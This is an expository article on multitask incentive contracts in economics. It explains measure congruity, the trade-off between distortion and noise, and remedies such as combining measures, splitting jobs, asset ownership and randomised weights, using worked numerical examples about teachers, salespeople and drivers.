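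The best bonus rate per patent is zero, even though patents and valuable discoveries rise and fall together in the laboratory's records while the scientists are on salary. Effort adds to value only in weeks when it adds nothing to patents, so E[VₑPₑ] is zero. Any bonus per patent would get the scientists to work only on the trivial variations. The correlation in the records would then weaken because some patents would come from effort that adds no value, which is an instance of Goodhart's law.

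A measure can also be almost uncorrelated with true value and still give the right incentives. Suppose the measure consists mostly of luck, but effort raises it in the same proportion as it raises true value. A risk-neutral agent who receives the right rate on the measure will then do exactly what the principal wants.

Gibbons credits Baker with clearing up this confusion in a 2000 article, and gives the example of accounting earnings and a firm's stock price. The two may be highly correlated because the business cycle moves both. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a division manager whose pay depends on earnings will ignore the long run. Gibbons concludes that "alignment is more important than noise". However, the agent in his model is risk-neutral, so noise cannot matter, and comparing its importance with that of alignment requires a model that includes risk.

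### Distortion as an angle

The calculation treats a salesperson's effort on bargain hunters and effort on new customers as two tasks, so the same arithmetic works for an agent who has several tasks and no private information. Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie published this version in 1994, and Baker's 2002 article interpreted it geometrically.

Let t = (t₁, …, tₙ) again be the agent's efforts. The true value is d·t = d₁t₁ + … + dₙtₙ, where dᵢ is the marginal product of task i for the true value. The measure is y·t + ε, where yᵢ is the marginal product of task i for the measure and ε is noise with variance σ². The agent's cost of effort is ½t·t, so all tasks are equally costly and effort on one does not make another easier or harder.

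A unit of effort on task i earns αyᵢ and costs tᵢ, so the agent chooses t = αy. Pay determines how hard the agent works, but the measure alone determines how that work splits between tasks. Substituting these efforts gives a surplus of

α(d·y) − ½α²(y·y) − ½rα²σ².

The best incentive strength is therefore

α = d·y/(y·y + rσ²),

and the surplus at this strength is ½(d·y)²/(y·y + rσ²). In the first best the agent would choose t = d, for a surplus of ½d·d.

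Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, splits the best achievable surplus into three factors:

- the first-best surplus, ½d·d
- congruity, (d·y)²/[(d·d)(y·y)]
- precision, y·y/(y·y + rσ²)

Congruity is the share of the first-best surplus that remains when the agent is risk-neutral, and precision is the share of that remainder left after the cost of risk. Multiplying the two gives the share of the first-best surplus that remains once the cost of risk is included.

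Congruity depends on the angle θ between d and y, drawn as arrows. The length of each arrow, |d| or |y|, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine of θ is d·y/(|d||y|), and congruity is the square of this cosine. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, so that paying for the measure rewards each task in proportion to its value. It is 0 if they are at right angles, and paying for the measure then brings in no true value. In the sales example, congruity is 100²/(125 × 125) = 0.64, which is the share of the first-best surplus in the table.

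Baker used the cosine as the index. Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, points out that squaring it makes the surplus proportional to the index. With a cosine of 0.5, for example, the principal gets a quarter of the first-best surplus. The paper also extends the index to several measures at once.

Without noise, the best strength becomes (|d|/|y|)cos θ. Gibbons calls the ratio of lengths "scaling" and the cosine "alignment". Scaling is only a matter of units. If a school marks its test out of 200 instead of 100, each point is worth half as much, so the best rate per point halves and nothing else changes. The same is true with noise if the noise doubles along with the marks. But if the measure becomes more responsive to effort while the noise stays the same, precision improves.

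*Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006) shows that the best incentive strength rises with this responsiveness until y·y equals rσ², then falls. When the measure barely responds to effort, pay depends mostly on luck, so a strong incentive is hardly worth its risk. Once the measure responds strongly, a lower rate is enough to get the same effort.

### A worked example, and incentives that are too strong

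Suppose a teacher has three activities: drilling basic skills, leading discussions, and coaching pupils in test-taking tricks, such as guessing well on multiple-choice questions. The tricks teach the pupils nothing of value, so d = (1, 1, 0). The test has no noise and responds to drill and tricks but not to discussion, so y = (1, 0, 1).

Here d·y = 1, while d·d and y·y are both 2, so congruity is 1²/(2 × 2) = ¼ and the angle between d and y is 60 degrees. The best incentive strength is ½, which leads the teacher to do half a unit of drill, half a unit of tricks and no discussion, for a surplus of ¼. In the first best, the teacher would do one unit of drill, one of discussion and no tricks, for a surplus of 1.

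At any strength α, the true value is α and the teacher's cost is α², so the surplus is α − α².

| Incentive strength α | Test result | True value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | −2 |

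The surplus falls to zero at twice the best incentive strength and is negative beyond that. But the true value rises all the way down the table, and at a strength of 2 it equals its first-best level, although the teacher still leads no discussions. A district that looked only at how much its pupils benefited would conclude that stronger incentives always work. It would miss the teacher's cost of effort, half of which comes from tricks. The district has to cover this cost through pay or the teacher will leave.

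The district can collect the whole surplus only by setting the base salary low enough. At a strength of ½, the bonus pays the teacher ½ for effort that costs ¼, so the base salary would have to be −¼. A negative salary would mean charging the teacher for the job, which schools don't do. If the base salary cannot go below zero, the district keeps α − 2α² at strength α, so it would choose a strength of ¼ and keep only ⅛.

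In this model, paying m times the best rate always yields 2m − m² times the best surplus, with or without noise. The surplus is therefore always zero at twice the best rate, as in this example. Small errors in the rate lose little of the surplus. For example, a rate 20 per cent too high loses only 4 per cent.

Distortion lowers the best rate, which makes large mistakes in setting the rate more likely. Suppose an employer overlooks the distortion and pays |d|/|y|, the best rate for a noiseless measure of the same length that points the same way as d. The surplus is then 2cos θ − 1 times the first best, instead of the cos²θ times that the best rate would give.

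| Angle between d and y | Share of first best at the best rate (congruity) | Share if the employer overlooks the distortion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 100% | 100% |
| 30° | 75% | 73% |
| 45° | 50% | 41% |
| 60° | 25% | 0% |
| 75° | 7% | −48% |

At angles up to about 45 degrees, setting the bonus rate as if there were no distortion loses much less value than the distortion itself. Beyond 60 degrees, the employer does better paying no bonus than paying that rate. In the teacher example, the angle is exactly 60 degrees and the rate that ignores the distortion is 1, so paying it is no better than paying no bonus.

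These calculations also assume that the tricks are useless but harmless. If each unit of tricks does half a unit of harm, for example because pupils who guess well don't get the help they need, then d = (1, 1, −½). The best strength falls to ¼ and the surplus to about 0.06. If a unit of tricks does as much harm as a unit of drill does good, the best strength is zero. The congruity index is less useful when tricks do harm, because its first best requires a negative amount of tricks (minus half a unit when d = (1, 1, −½)), which is impossible. It is safer to compare the surplus with the achievable first best of 1.

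### Trading alignment against noise

With risk included, the factors show how much noise is worth accepting for a better-aligned measure. Suppose the district could replace the test with classroom inspections that respond equally to drill and discussion and not at all to tricks. Congruity would be 1, but the measure would be noisy because inspectors disagree. The surplus would be 2/(2 + rσ²).

The noiseless test yields ¼, so the inspections are better when rσ² is less than 6. If rσ² is 2, they yield ½, twice as much as the test. The test is better if the teachers are very risk-averse or the inspectors' judgments are nearly random. Gibbons's ranking of alignment above noise is a reasonable presumption when the measure is badly distorted, but not a general rule.

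Kaarbøe and Olsen report that Baker's 2002 article used this trade-off to explain some puzzles, including why employers often put little weight on measures with very little noise, and why apparently informative measures become less informative when pay depends on them. Schools may give standardised tests for years without using them to reward teachers. In the teacher example, a test without a bonus gives the teacher no reason to coach tricks, so a higher score would mean better basic skills. With any bonus, half of the increase in the score comes from tricks.

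All of these calculations need d, the marginal products for the true value. The principal can know d and still be unable to pay for the true value directly. For example, a head teacher can have a good idea of what an hour of discussion is usually worth without being able to prove in a dispute how many good hours a given teacher provided. Even so, few employers could write down d with any precision, so the angle is more useful for reasoning about measures than as a figure to calculate from the accounts.

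### When some tasks cost more than others

The squared cosine gives the right answer only if every task is equally hard for the agent and doing one doesn't make another easier or harder. Schnedler (2008), in *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?*, found that otherwise the best measure also depends on how hard each task is for the agent, and tilts towards the easier ones.

The general version writes the cost of effort as tᵀKt, where K is a matrix. Its diagonal holds the cost of each task, and its other entries hold the interactions between tasks. The earlier cost function is the special case in which K is half the identity matrix. The agent now chooses t = ½αK⁻¹y, where K⁻¹ is the inverse of K, and the best achievable surplus is

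¼(dᵀK⁻¹y)²/(yᵀK⁻¹y + 2rσ²).

The first-best surplus is ¼dᵀK⁻¹d. Dividing as before gives

congruity = (dᵀK⁻¹y)²/[(yᵀK⁻¹y)(dᵀK⁻¹d)],

precision = yᵀK⁻¹y/(yᵀK⁻¹y + 2rσ²).

Each ordinary product is now weighted by K⁻¹, which gives more weight to tasks that are easier for the agent. The agent does more of an easier task for the same pay, so the measure's reward for that task has a larger effect. Budde prints K instead of K⁻¹ in parts of both formulas, but the paper's worked example correctly uses K⁻¹.

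In that example, the principal values only the first of two tasks, so d = (1, 0), and the tasks are complements. For instance, a publisher might want translated pages and have no use for the translator's glossary, though translating and compiling the glossary each make the other easier. The cost is t₁² + t₂² − t₁t₂. In the first best, the translator does ⅔ of a unit of translation and ⅓ of a unit of glossary work, because the glossary work lowers the cost of translating by more than it adds. The surplus is ⅓.

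Suppose the measure counts pages and glossary entries equally, so y = (1, 1). The squared cosine is ½. But dᵀK⁻¹y is 2, yᵀK⁻¹y is 4 and dᵀK⁻¹d is 4/3, so the corrected congruity is 4/(4 × 4/3) = ¾. At the best rate of ½, the translator does half a unit of each task and, without noise, the surplus is ¼, which is three quarters of ⅓. The measure is less distorting than the squared cosine implies, because the publisher wants some glossary work.

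Budde describes the ¾ as the squared cosine of the angle between the first-best efforts and the efforts that the measure brings about. The ordinary angle gives 0.9, and ¾ results only if the angle, too, is weighted by the cost matrix.

One way around the problem is to redefine the tasks so that they are independent and equally costly, and then use the squared cosine. If the tasks differ in cost but don't interact, this only changes the units of effort. If they interact, the new tasks are hard to interpret. In the translation example, one of them is proportional to glossary work minus translation, which isn't a task anyone could be assigned.

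### Why an aligned measure can lose

An aligned measure still has a congruity of 1 in the corrected formula, whatever the costs are. It therefore remains the best measure without noise or risk aversion, but when both are present, a distorted measure that looks equally informative can be better.

The *signal-to-noise ratio*, y·y/σ², is a common way to compare how informative measures are. In Budde's example, a measure that counts only pages has y = (1, 0) and a variance of 1, while a measure that counts both pages and glossary entries has a variance of 2. Both have a ratio of 1. The pages-only measure is perfectly aligned, but the combined measure yields a higher surplus if the translator's risk aversion r is above 2. This is because the two tasks are complementary, so the translator responds more strongly to a measure that rewards both, and the publisher can get the same effort with less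 risk.

In this case, the distorted measure yields at most an eighth more than the aligned one, even with extreme risk aversion.

It can be much larger when tasks differ in cost. Suppose that drill and discussion are each worth 1 per unit to the district, but discussion is four times as costly to the teacher as the same amount of drill, so the total cost is ½t₁² + 2t₂². We can compare four measures, first without noise and then with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 and a risk aversion of 1.

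| What the measure counts | y | Squared cosine | Corrected congruity | Surplus without noise | Surplus with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drill only | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Discussion only | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| Both equally | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.24 |
| Mostly drill | (1, 0.4) | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.275 |

The drill-only and discussion-only measures have the same squared cosine, but the drill-only measure is four times as good without noise and ten times as good with it. With noise, it is also slightly better than the aligned measure, and the best measure counts discussion at 0.4 of its true weight.

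The weights in the last row come from a formula in Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics*, an earlier working paper on the same question. Among measures with the same signal-to-noise ratio ρ, the best one has

y proportional to (I + (2r/ρ)K)⁻¹d.

If r is zero, this reduces to y proportional to d, the aligned measure. As risk aversion rises or the signal-to-noise ratio falls, the weight shifts towards tasks with lower effort costs. Schnedler proves that the aligned measure is best for every possible d only if all tasks are equally costly and independent.

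The best measure depends on how much effort the principal can induce for a given amount of risk. An agent responds weakly to a reward for a costly task, so rewarding that task mostly adds risk. The best measure therefore does not put extra weight on costly but valuable tasks to make up for the agent's reluctance. Schnedler shows that it can be almost at right angles to the true value. Suppose a unit of one task is worth nine times as much as a unit of another and is seventeen times as costly. With r and ρ both equal to 1, the best measure weights the two equally and yields about twice the surplus of a measure aligned with the true value.

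The result depends on what one holds constant in the comparison. Schnedler also proposes a signal-to-noise ratio that accounts for the agent's costs, yᵀK⁻¹y/σ². Among measures with the same ratio, the aligned one is always best, because they are equally precise and differ only in congruity. The comparisons above therefore put the aligned measure at a slight disadvantage, since it was less precise than its rivals once the agent's costs are counted.

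An employer choosing between real measures usually cannot hold either ratio constant and has to compare the surpluses directly, which requires knowing the agent's costs as well as d. Schnedler points out that the agent has an incentive to misrepresent these costs if the employer designs the scheme. If the agent designs it, they may not know how much each task is worth to the employer. The same measure can also be good for one worker and bad for another who finds different parts of the job easy.

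### Rewards outside the contract

In the models so far, the agent works only for the bonus. Kaarbøe and Olsen add career incentives of the kind Holmström described, in which future pay depends on current results. When only the true value and a single contractible measure are observable, better alignment still raises both the optimal incentive strength and the surplus.

This changes if other people observe something about the quality of the work that cannot be written into a contract. Suppose that quantity and quality are each worth 1 per unit, and that the agent puts one unit of effort into quality even without a bonus, in the hope of impressing future employers. Assume that there is no noise and that the cost of effort is ½t·t. A bonus on an aligned measure, y = (1, 1), would increase both kinds of effort by the same amount. The best strength for this bonus is ½, which gives half a unit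 of quantity, one and a half units of quality, and a surplus of ¾. A bonus of strength 1 on quantity alone, y = (1, 0), produces one unit of each and a surplus of 1, which is the first best, even though this measure has a congruity of only ½.

The congruity of a measure is therefore informative only if the measure is the agent's main source of incentives. Otherwise, the bonus should reward whatever the agent's other incentives do not, and a lopsided measure may do this better than a balanced one.

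*The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) applies this reasoning to the choice of a manager for a company that pursues both profit and social impact but can measure profit much better. Such a company may do best to appoint a manager who cares more about impact than its investors do. It can then reward profit strongly without drawing the manager away from impact, because the profit incentive counteracts the manager's bias toward impact. A strong bonus for profit is therefore not good evidence that a manager cares only about money.

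## What can an employer do when every available measure is distorted?

Lowering the piece rate limits the harm a distorted measure does but doesn't make the measure less distorted. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can also decide who does which tasks, who owns the equipment and what people may do during working hours. Later work adds the options of keeping people unsure how their pay will be calculated, relying on a manager's judgement, and hiring people whose priorities differ from the employer's.

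### Adding measures

Two distorted measures can add up to an undistorted one. Take the teacher who divides effort between drill, discussion and coaching in test-taking tricks, where the true value is d = (1, 1, 0) and the test is y₁ = (1, 0, 1). Suppose the district also surveys pupils about how interesting their lessons are. Discussion raises the survey result and coaching in tricks lowers it because pupils find it boring, so y₂ = (0, 1, −1). Each measure has a congruity of ¼, but their sum, y₁ + y₂ = (1, 1, 0), equals d. A teacher who is paid 1 per unit of each measure gains nothing from coaching in tricks, since it lowers the survey result by as much as it raises the test score, and therefore chooses the first-best efforts.

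In general, the distortion disappears if some weighted sum of the measures' marginal products equals d. The measures then *span* the true value. As many independent measures as there are tasks will always do this, and fewer may be enough, as here. Otherwise the employer can only get as close to d as possible. Let the columns of the matrix Y be the marginal products of the measures, and let α be the list of piece rates. The agent chooses t = Yα, and without noise the best rates are

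α = (YᵀY)⁻¹Yᵀd,

a formula that Budde credits to Feltham and Xie. This is also the formula for a regression, but one that fits the marginal products of the true value, task by task. A regression of past results on past scores could go wrong in the same way as the correlation between patents and discoveries.

A second measure with the same flaw as the first helps much less. If the district adds an oral exam that responds to discussion and tricks, y₂ = (0, 1, 1), the surplus rises only from ¼ to ⅓.

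Budde applies this reasoning to the *balanced scorecard*, a set of financial and non-financial measures that managers use together. He calls a scorecard balanced if any change in the agent's efforts that affects one measure also affects the true value or at least one other measure. A linear contract based on such a scorecard achieves the first best when the agent is risk-neutral.

Noise makes this more expensive. With risk aversion r and noise covariance matrix Σ, the best rates are (YᵀY + rΣ)⁻¹Yᵀd. In the table, the test is noiseless, the survey is noisy and r is 1. The amount of drill equals the rate on the test, and the amount of discussion equals the rate on the survey.

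| Variance of the survey | Rate on the test | Rate on the survey | Tricks | Surplus | Surplus with equal rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| No survey | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | – |

As the survey gets noisier, the district should rely on it less and accept more tricks. The last column shows the results of equal rates, which always remove the distortion. When the variance is 9, equal rates yield less than using the test alone.

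Datar, Kulp and Lambert (2001), in *Balancing Performance Measures*, describe the same trade-off between congruity and the agent's risk. They also find that making a measure more responsive to effort, even a perfectly congruent one, need not increase its weight. *Aggregating Performance Measures in Multi-Task Agencies* concludes that weights that remove the distortion are optimal only if they also make the evaluation as precise as possible. This condition seems slightly too strict, because if the test and the survey are equally noisy, equal rates are best at any level of noise, even though the test alone has a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the sum.

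New measures also cost money. *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele, 2007) compares an employer who invests in measurement directly with one who hires a supervisor to do it. The employer cannot contract on the supervisor's effort either, which creates a second incentive problem. Hiring a supervisor is generally worthwhile only if the free measures are distorted enough and the employer can evaluate the supervisor fairly precisely.

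Thiele also cites the business school at the University of Rochester, which changed how it evaluated and rewarded staff in the early 1990s to improve teaching. Teaching improved significantly, but research output fell. The school may have wanted this trade-off, but the case shows that a new measure can draw effort away from work that was already measured.

### Splitting the job

If drill and discussion compete for the same teacher's time, the school can assign them to different teachers. Suppose each of two teachers has a cost of ½(t₁ + t₂ − 1)², so that on a fixed wage each does one unit of work in total, of either kind. A unit of either kind is worth 1, the test measures drill perfectly, and the school needs at least one unit of discussion. On fixed wages, the two teachers provide one unit of each, for a surplus of 2. A teacher who has both duties will stop leading discussions if offered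 a bonus for drill. But if one teacher leads all the discussions on a fixed wage and the other only drills, at a piece rate of 1, drill doubles and the surplus rises to 2.5.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a more general result for two identical workers and many small tasks. The employer should put the tasks that are hardest to measure in one job and the easiest in the other, and give the worker with the easily measured tasks stronger incentives and more work. Two workers should also never share responsibility for a task. Anyone with an incentive to do a task bears some of the risk in its measurement, so the employer would have to compensate both workers for that risk.

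The result depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that only the total amount of work matters to the worker. In the earlier example where discussion is worth twice as much as drill, each teacher enjoys the first stretch of both kinds of work. Two all-round teachers on fixed wages then produce a surplus of 5.33, while two specialists produce 4.5. Holmstrom and Milgrom also accept that an employer cannot always separate tasks. For example, a factory worker who makes parts also determines their quality.

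*Teams versus individual accountability* (Corts, 2007) argues that shared responsibility can be better than individual accountability. A firm has two customers, and each needs both selling and after-sales care. The firm can measure only its sales to each customer, and one task raises sales γ times as much as the other, although both are worth the same to the firm. If each salesperson does both tasks for one customer, the firm has only one measure to motivate two tasks. If one person sells to both customers and the other provides after-sales care to both, each person's two tasks affect different measures, so the firm can set a separate commission rate for each.

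The table gives total surplus when each task is worth 1 per unit and costs ½e², first without risk and then with rσ² = 1.

| γ | One customer each, no risk | Shared customers, no risk | One customer each, with risk | Shared customers, with risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.47 | 2 | 1.39 | 1.44 |

Sharing always achieves the first best when there is no risk, but when there is risk it is better only if the distortion is severe, because each person's pay depends on two noisy measures. More generally, the employer needs at least as many independent measures as any one person has tasks, so an employer with few measures may need to divide the work among more people.

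Corts also finds that sharing jobs can be better than separating them when one measure is precise and the other is very noisy, a case in which Holmstrom and Milgrom would separate them. The models differ in two ways. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume one measure per task, so the worker with the easily measured tasks faces no remaining distortion. Their other worker does useful work on a fixed wage, whereas in Corts's model nobody works without incentive pay.

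Corts cites a survey of American clothing manufacturers in which 98 per cent of firms with traditional assembly lines paid individual piece rates and none used group incentives. Of the firms organised in teams, 80 per cent used group incentives. The survey confirms that firms tend to combine teamwork with group pay, but it doesn't show that they do so to reduce distortion.

### Changing who owns the asset

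A taxi driver brings in fares and looks after the car. The firm can count the fares but cannot easily measure how much the driver's care preserves the car's value. A driver on commission has no reason to look after a car the firm owns, whereas a driver who owns the car bears the loss in value from neglecting it.

Ownership also creates the opposite problem. An owner-driver who received little of the fares would spend too much time on the car and too little on the road, so ownership has to come with a high commission. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 2, when both activities are important, an employee should receive a fixed wage and an independent contractor should receive strong incentives. Contractors bear more risk, so employment is better when workers are very risk-averse, or when output or the asset's value is noisy.

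For example, suppose the fares are worth 2√t₁, upkeep adds 2√t₂ to the car's value, and the driver's cost is ½(t₁ + t₂ − 1)². An employee on a fixed wage gives half a unit of time to each activity, for a surplus of 2.83. An owner-driver who keeps all the fares gives a full unit to each, for a surplus of 3.5 minus the cost of risk. If fares involve no luck, the car's value has variance σ², and the driver's risk aversion is r, ownership gives the larger surplus when rσ² is below about 1.34.

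Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from the electronic components industry, where firms use their own sales force in some districts and independent representatives in others. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how difficult managers thought it was to measure an individual's sales. In-house forces were also more common where nonselling activities, such as promoting new products, mattered more. An independent representative has no reason to do this work if it benefits only the manufacturer.

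Their other evidence comes from McDonald's and Burger King, which owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. Since the two kinds of restaurant are otherwise very similar, this is good evidence that strong incentives go with ownership.

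The prediction about risk matches the evidence less well. It implies that companies should own more of their outlets where results are noisier, but they franchise more in riskier settings, which seems to fit Prendergast's account of delegation better. Measurement problems may still explain why a franchisee who is given authority over an outlet also owns it.

### Restricting what people may do

An employer can also encourage a task by banning activities that compete with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider personal business during working hours, such as private phone calls, and assume that banning an activity is easier than rationing it.

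Suppose an hour of work is worth 1 to the employer, and t hours of personal calls are worth √t to the employee. An employee with a piece rate of α makes calls until another hour of them is worth only α, which happens after 1/(4α²) hours. The calls are then worth 1/(2α) in total, or 2α per hour. The employer should allow them if 2α is more than 1, because the employee will accept a lower salary in exchange. At a rate of ¾, the employee spends 0.44 hours on calls worth 0.67, so the employer should allow them. At a rate of ¼, the employee spends four hours on calls worth 2, so the employer should ban them.

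Workers with stronger incentives should therefore have more freedom. A salesperson on commission can have more of it than a bureaucrat on a salary, whose time the employer can direct only through rules. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that the rigid rules of bureaucracies are a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. They also predict that people who work from home will have more performance-related pay, though they support this only with casual observation.

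The employer may be right to ban a more valuable activity and allow a less valuable one if people are more likely to overdo the first. The ban can also apply to part of the job. If the district in the teacher example could stop teachers from coaching tricks, the best bonus based on the test alone would raise the surplus from ¼ to ½. But the teacher would still lead no discussions, and the district would have to know what happens in the classroom to enforce the ban.

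Restrictions could also explain the sales-force evidence. A firm that cannot measure a salesperson's results may want to stop that person from selling other manufacturers' products, which is probably easier if the salesperson is an employee.

### Keeping the weights uncertain

An employer may have a measure for every task and still get unbalanced effort, because employees know better than the employer which tasks are easy for them. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study an employee who finds one of two tasks λ times as burdensome as the other. The employer wants a balance of both, but only the employee knows which task is more burdensome.

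If the employer pays the same known rate for both tasks, the agent does only the easy one. To make an agent willing to do both, the employer would have to pay λ times as much for the hard one. But an agent of the opposite type, who finds that task easy, would like this contract even more and would do only that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of known linear contracts can get both types to work on both tasks.

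Their alternative is to toss a coin. With equal probability, the agent earns β per unit of the first measure and kβ per unit of the second, or the other way round, and learns which only after doing the work. A risk-averse agent insures against the coin toss by working on both tasks. If the agent does some of each, the gap between the two efforts is

ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)],

so it shrinks as the agent becomes more risk-averse or the two pay schemes become more different. Setting k to zero means paying for only one randomly chosen task, much as an exam covers only part of the syllabus. With k = 0, λ = 1.25, r = 1 and β = 2.25, the agent does 0.5 units of the easy task and 0.4 of the hard one. If both rates were known and equal to 1, the agent would bear the same cost of effort but do one unit of the easy task and none of the hard one.

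The employer has to pay the agent for the extra risk. In this example, uncertainty about the coin toss costs very little (about 0.006) because the agent's efforts on the two tasks are nearly balanced. Measurement noise costs more because the employer has to pay a higher rate on one task instead of spreading the pay over both. If the noise in the two measures is independent, the noise costs about two and a half times as much as it would under equal, known rates.

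A known contract is better than random weights if the employer knows which task the agent finds easier, if the agent is not risk-averse enough to balance effort between the tasks, or if the employer doesn't value balance much. Random weights are better than any known linear contract when, for example, the employer values balance enough and the agent only slightly prefers one task. A known nonlinear contract could in principle do even better, but Ederer and colleagues argue that it would be too complicated to describe and understand.

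They mention the *U.S. News* ranking of American law schools as a case where known weights encouraged gaming. Law schools cut full-time enrollment to raise their median test scores and created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures. The publisher then signalled that it would reveal less about its method. Keeping the weights secret deters gaming less than setting them by coin toss, because schools can guess secret weights from past rankings.

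### Relying on judgement and a long relationship

A head teacher may be able to tell a good classroom discussion from a bad one without being able to prove it in court. The school can then promise a bonus at the head's discretion. The promise is not legally enforceable, so it motivates the teacher only if the teacher believes the school will keep it to preserve the relationship. Economists call such an agreement a *relational contract*.

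Budde shows that the usable measures affect how believable the promise is. Suppose there is no noise, everyone is risk-neutral and the school keeps the surplus. The head sees the true value d·t and promises a bonus of 1 per unit. The teacher does one unit each of drill and discussion, earns a bonus of 2, and produces a surplus of 1. By breaking the promise, the school would save 2 now but lose the teacher's trust. With no other measure to fall back on, it would then lose a surplus of 1 every year, so it keeps the promise if its annual discount rate, which includes the chance that the teacher leaves, is below 50 per cent. If it could fall back on the test, it would lose only ¾ a year and the rate would have to be below 37.5 per cent, so a better fallback makes breaking the promise more tempting.

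The test is more useful as part of the contract. The school can pay 1 per unit of the test score by formal contract and promise another 1 per unit of the pupil survey, which we now assume a court cannot verify. The teacher again makes the first-best efforts, but the promised part of the bonus is only 1. The school keeps its promise at any discount rate below 75 per cent. Budde finds that adding subjective rewards improves most formal contracts, and that a combination can reach the first best where a formal contract alone cannot.

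These calculations assume that the head judges accurately and fairly. In a field study Budde mentions, a large financial services company let managers choose the weights on different measures. They gave most of the weight to the financial ones, so discretion did little to correct the imbalance. Discretion also gives employees a reason to spend time winning over the person who judges them, which Holmstrom and Milgrom list among the activities that bureaucratic rules are meant to limit.

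### Hiring people with a different bias

If pay pulls people towards the measured part of the job, an employer can hire someone biased towards the unmeasured part. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, calculate how strong this bias should be. In their model, a manager decides what share a of a resource goes to profit, leaving 1 − a for social impact. Before deciding, the manager sees how productive each use would be and how much it would raise each measure. The firm's default share for profit is a\*, and the manager's is m. Departing from these defaults reduces the firm's payoff by ½k(a − a\*)² and the manager's by ½c(a − m)².

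Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the correlations between measured and actual productivity for profit and impact. If productivity varies equally in both uses and both measures, the best manager has

m = a\* + (ρ₂ − ρ₁)/(3c + k).

For example, suppose the firm would split the resource equally by default, c and k are both 1, and the correlations are 0.9 for profit and 0.1 for impact. The best manager would put only 30 per cent into profit by default.

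| | Manager who shares the firm's default | Best manager |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager's default share for profit | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Pay per unit of measured profit | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Pay per unit of measured impact | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Average share that goes to profit | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Surplus added by incentive pay | 0.152 | 0.165 |

The biased manager has stronger profit incentives but still splits the resource equally on average. The gain from hiring this manager is only about 9 per cent of what incentive pay adds. There is no gain if the manager has no private information, or if the measures are perfect or useless, and in those cases the firm should hire a manager who shares its default.

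*The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* notes that hospitals tie their chief executives' pay mainly to financial results and that some churches pay their clergy for performance. These facts seem consistent with its argument, but an organisation that cared only about money would also pay this way, so they are weak evidence on whether the leaders are biased towards the mission.

A firm also has to find out what candidates care about. Candidates may signal this through donations, volunteering or past decisions, and the paper shows that these signals can exaggerate the differences between candidates. In the paper's model, people who care more about the unmeasured task receive stronger incentives on the measured one. A related model by Bénabou and Tirole predicts that such people choose weaker incentives on the measured task when motivation is private information.

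### Which remedies require knowing what is missing

An employer who combines several measures must know the value of every task and how each measure responds to it. If the employer overlooks a task, the weights can look balanced and still give nobody a reason to do that task. To use random weights, the employer needs a measure for every task it cares about, but it doesn't need to know which one the agent would neglect. To split jobs, it must be able to list the hard-to-measure tasks and assign them to someone.

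A firm that hires a manager biased toward a neglected area needs only a rough idea of that area, because the manager decides what to do within it. An employer that bans distracting activities must know what takes time away from the job, which may be easier to see than what is being neglected. Subjective evaluation requires the employer to recognise good work afterwards, but not to describe it in advance.

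Making the worker the owner of the asset requires the least knowledge from the employer. A taxi firm that knows nothing about engines can rely on an owner-driver to look after one, if the driver knows about engines and the care affects the car's value. But ownership gives the worker no incentive to consider effects that don't change the asset's value. For example, an owner-driver has no more financial reason than an employee to be kind to a passenger who will never ride in that taxi again.

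## Do people paid on partial measures neglect the rest?

Paying people on a partial measure usually raises the measure, but the evidence on whether they neglect the rest of the job is mixed. Factory workers in China made more defective goods when they could earn a bonus for quantity. In Kenya, prizes for teachers whose pupils did well in an exam had no detectable effect on several broader measures of schooling. Some researchers find higher-quality work under piece rates. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether anyone can see the work that isn't rewarded and trace it to the person who did it.

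### Why neglect is hard to observe

To test the theory, a researcher has to observe work that the employer does not reward. Such work is often missing from the employer's records, because an employer who could measure it well would probably pay for it. When it is recorded, workers usually know that the employer can see it, and those who expect to stay in the job have a reason to keep up its quality even if the contract does not mention it. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, argue that this may be why earlier studies found little neglect.

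People's reports of their own work are not reliable either. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, studied a prize scheme for Kenyan teachers. Of the teachers interviewed, 75 per cent said they had set more homework because of the scheme, but pupils in their schools reported no more homework than pupils elsewhere.

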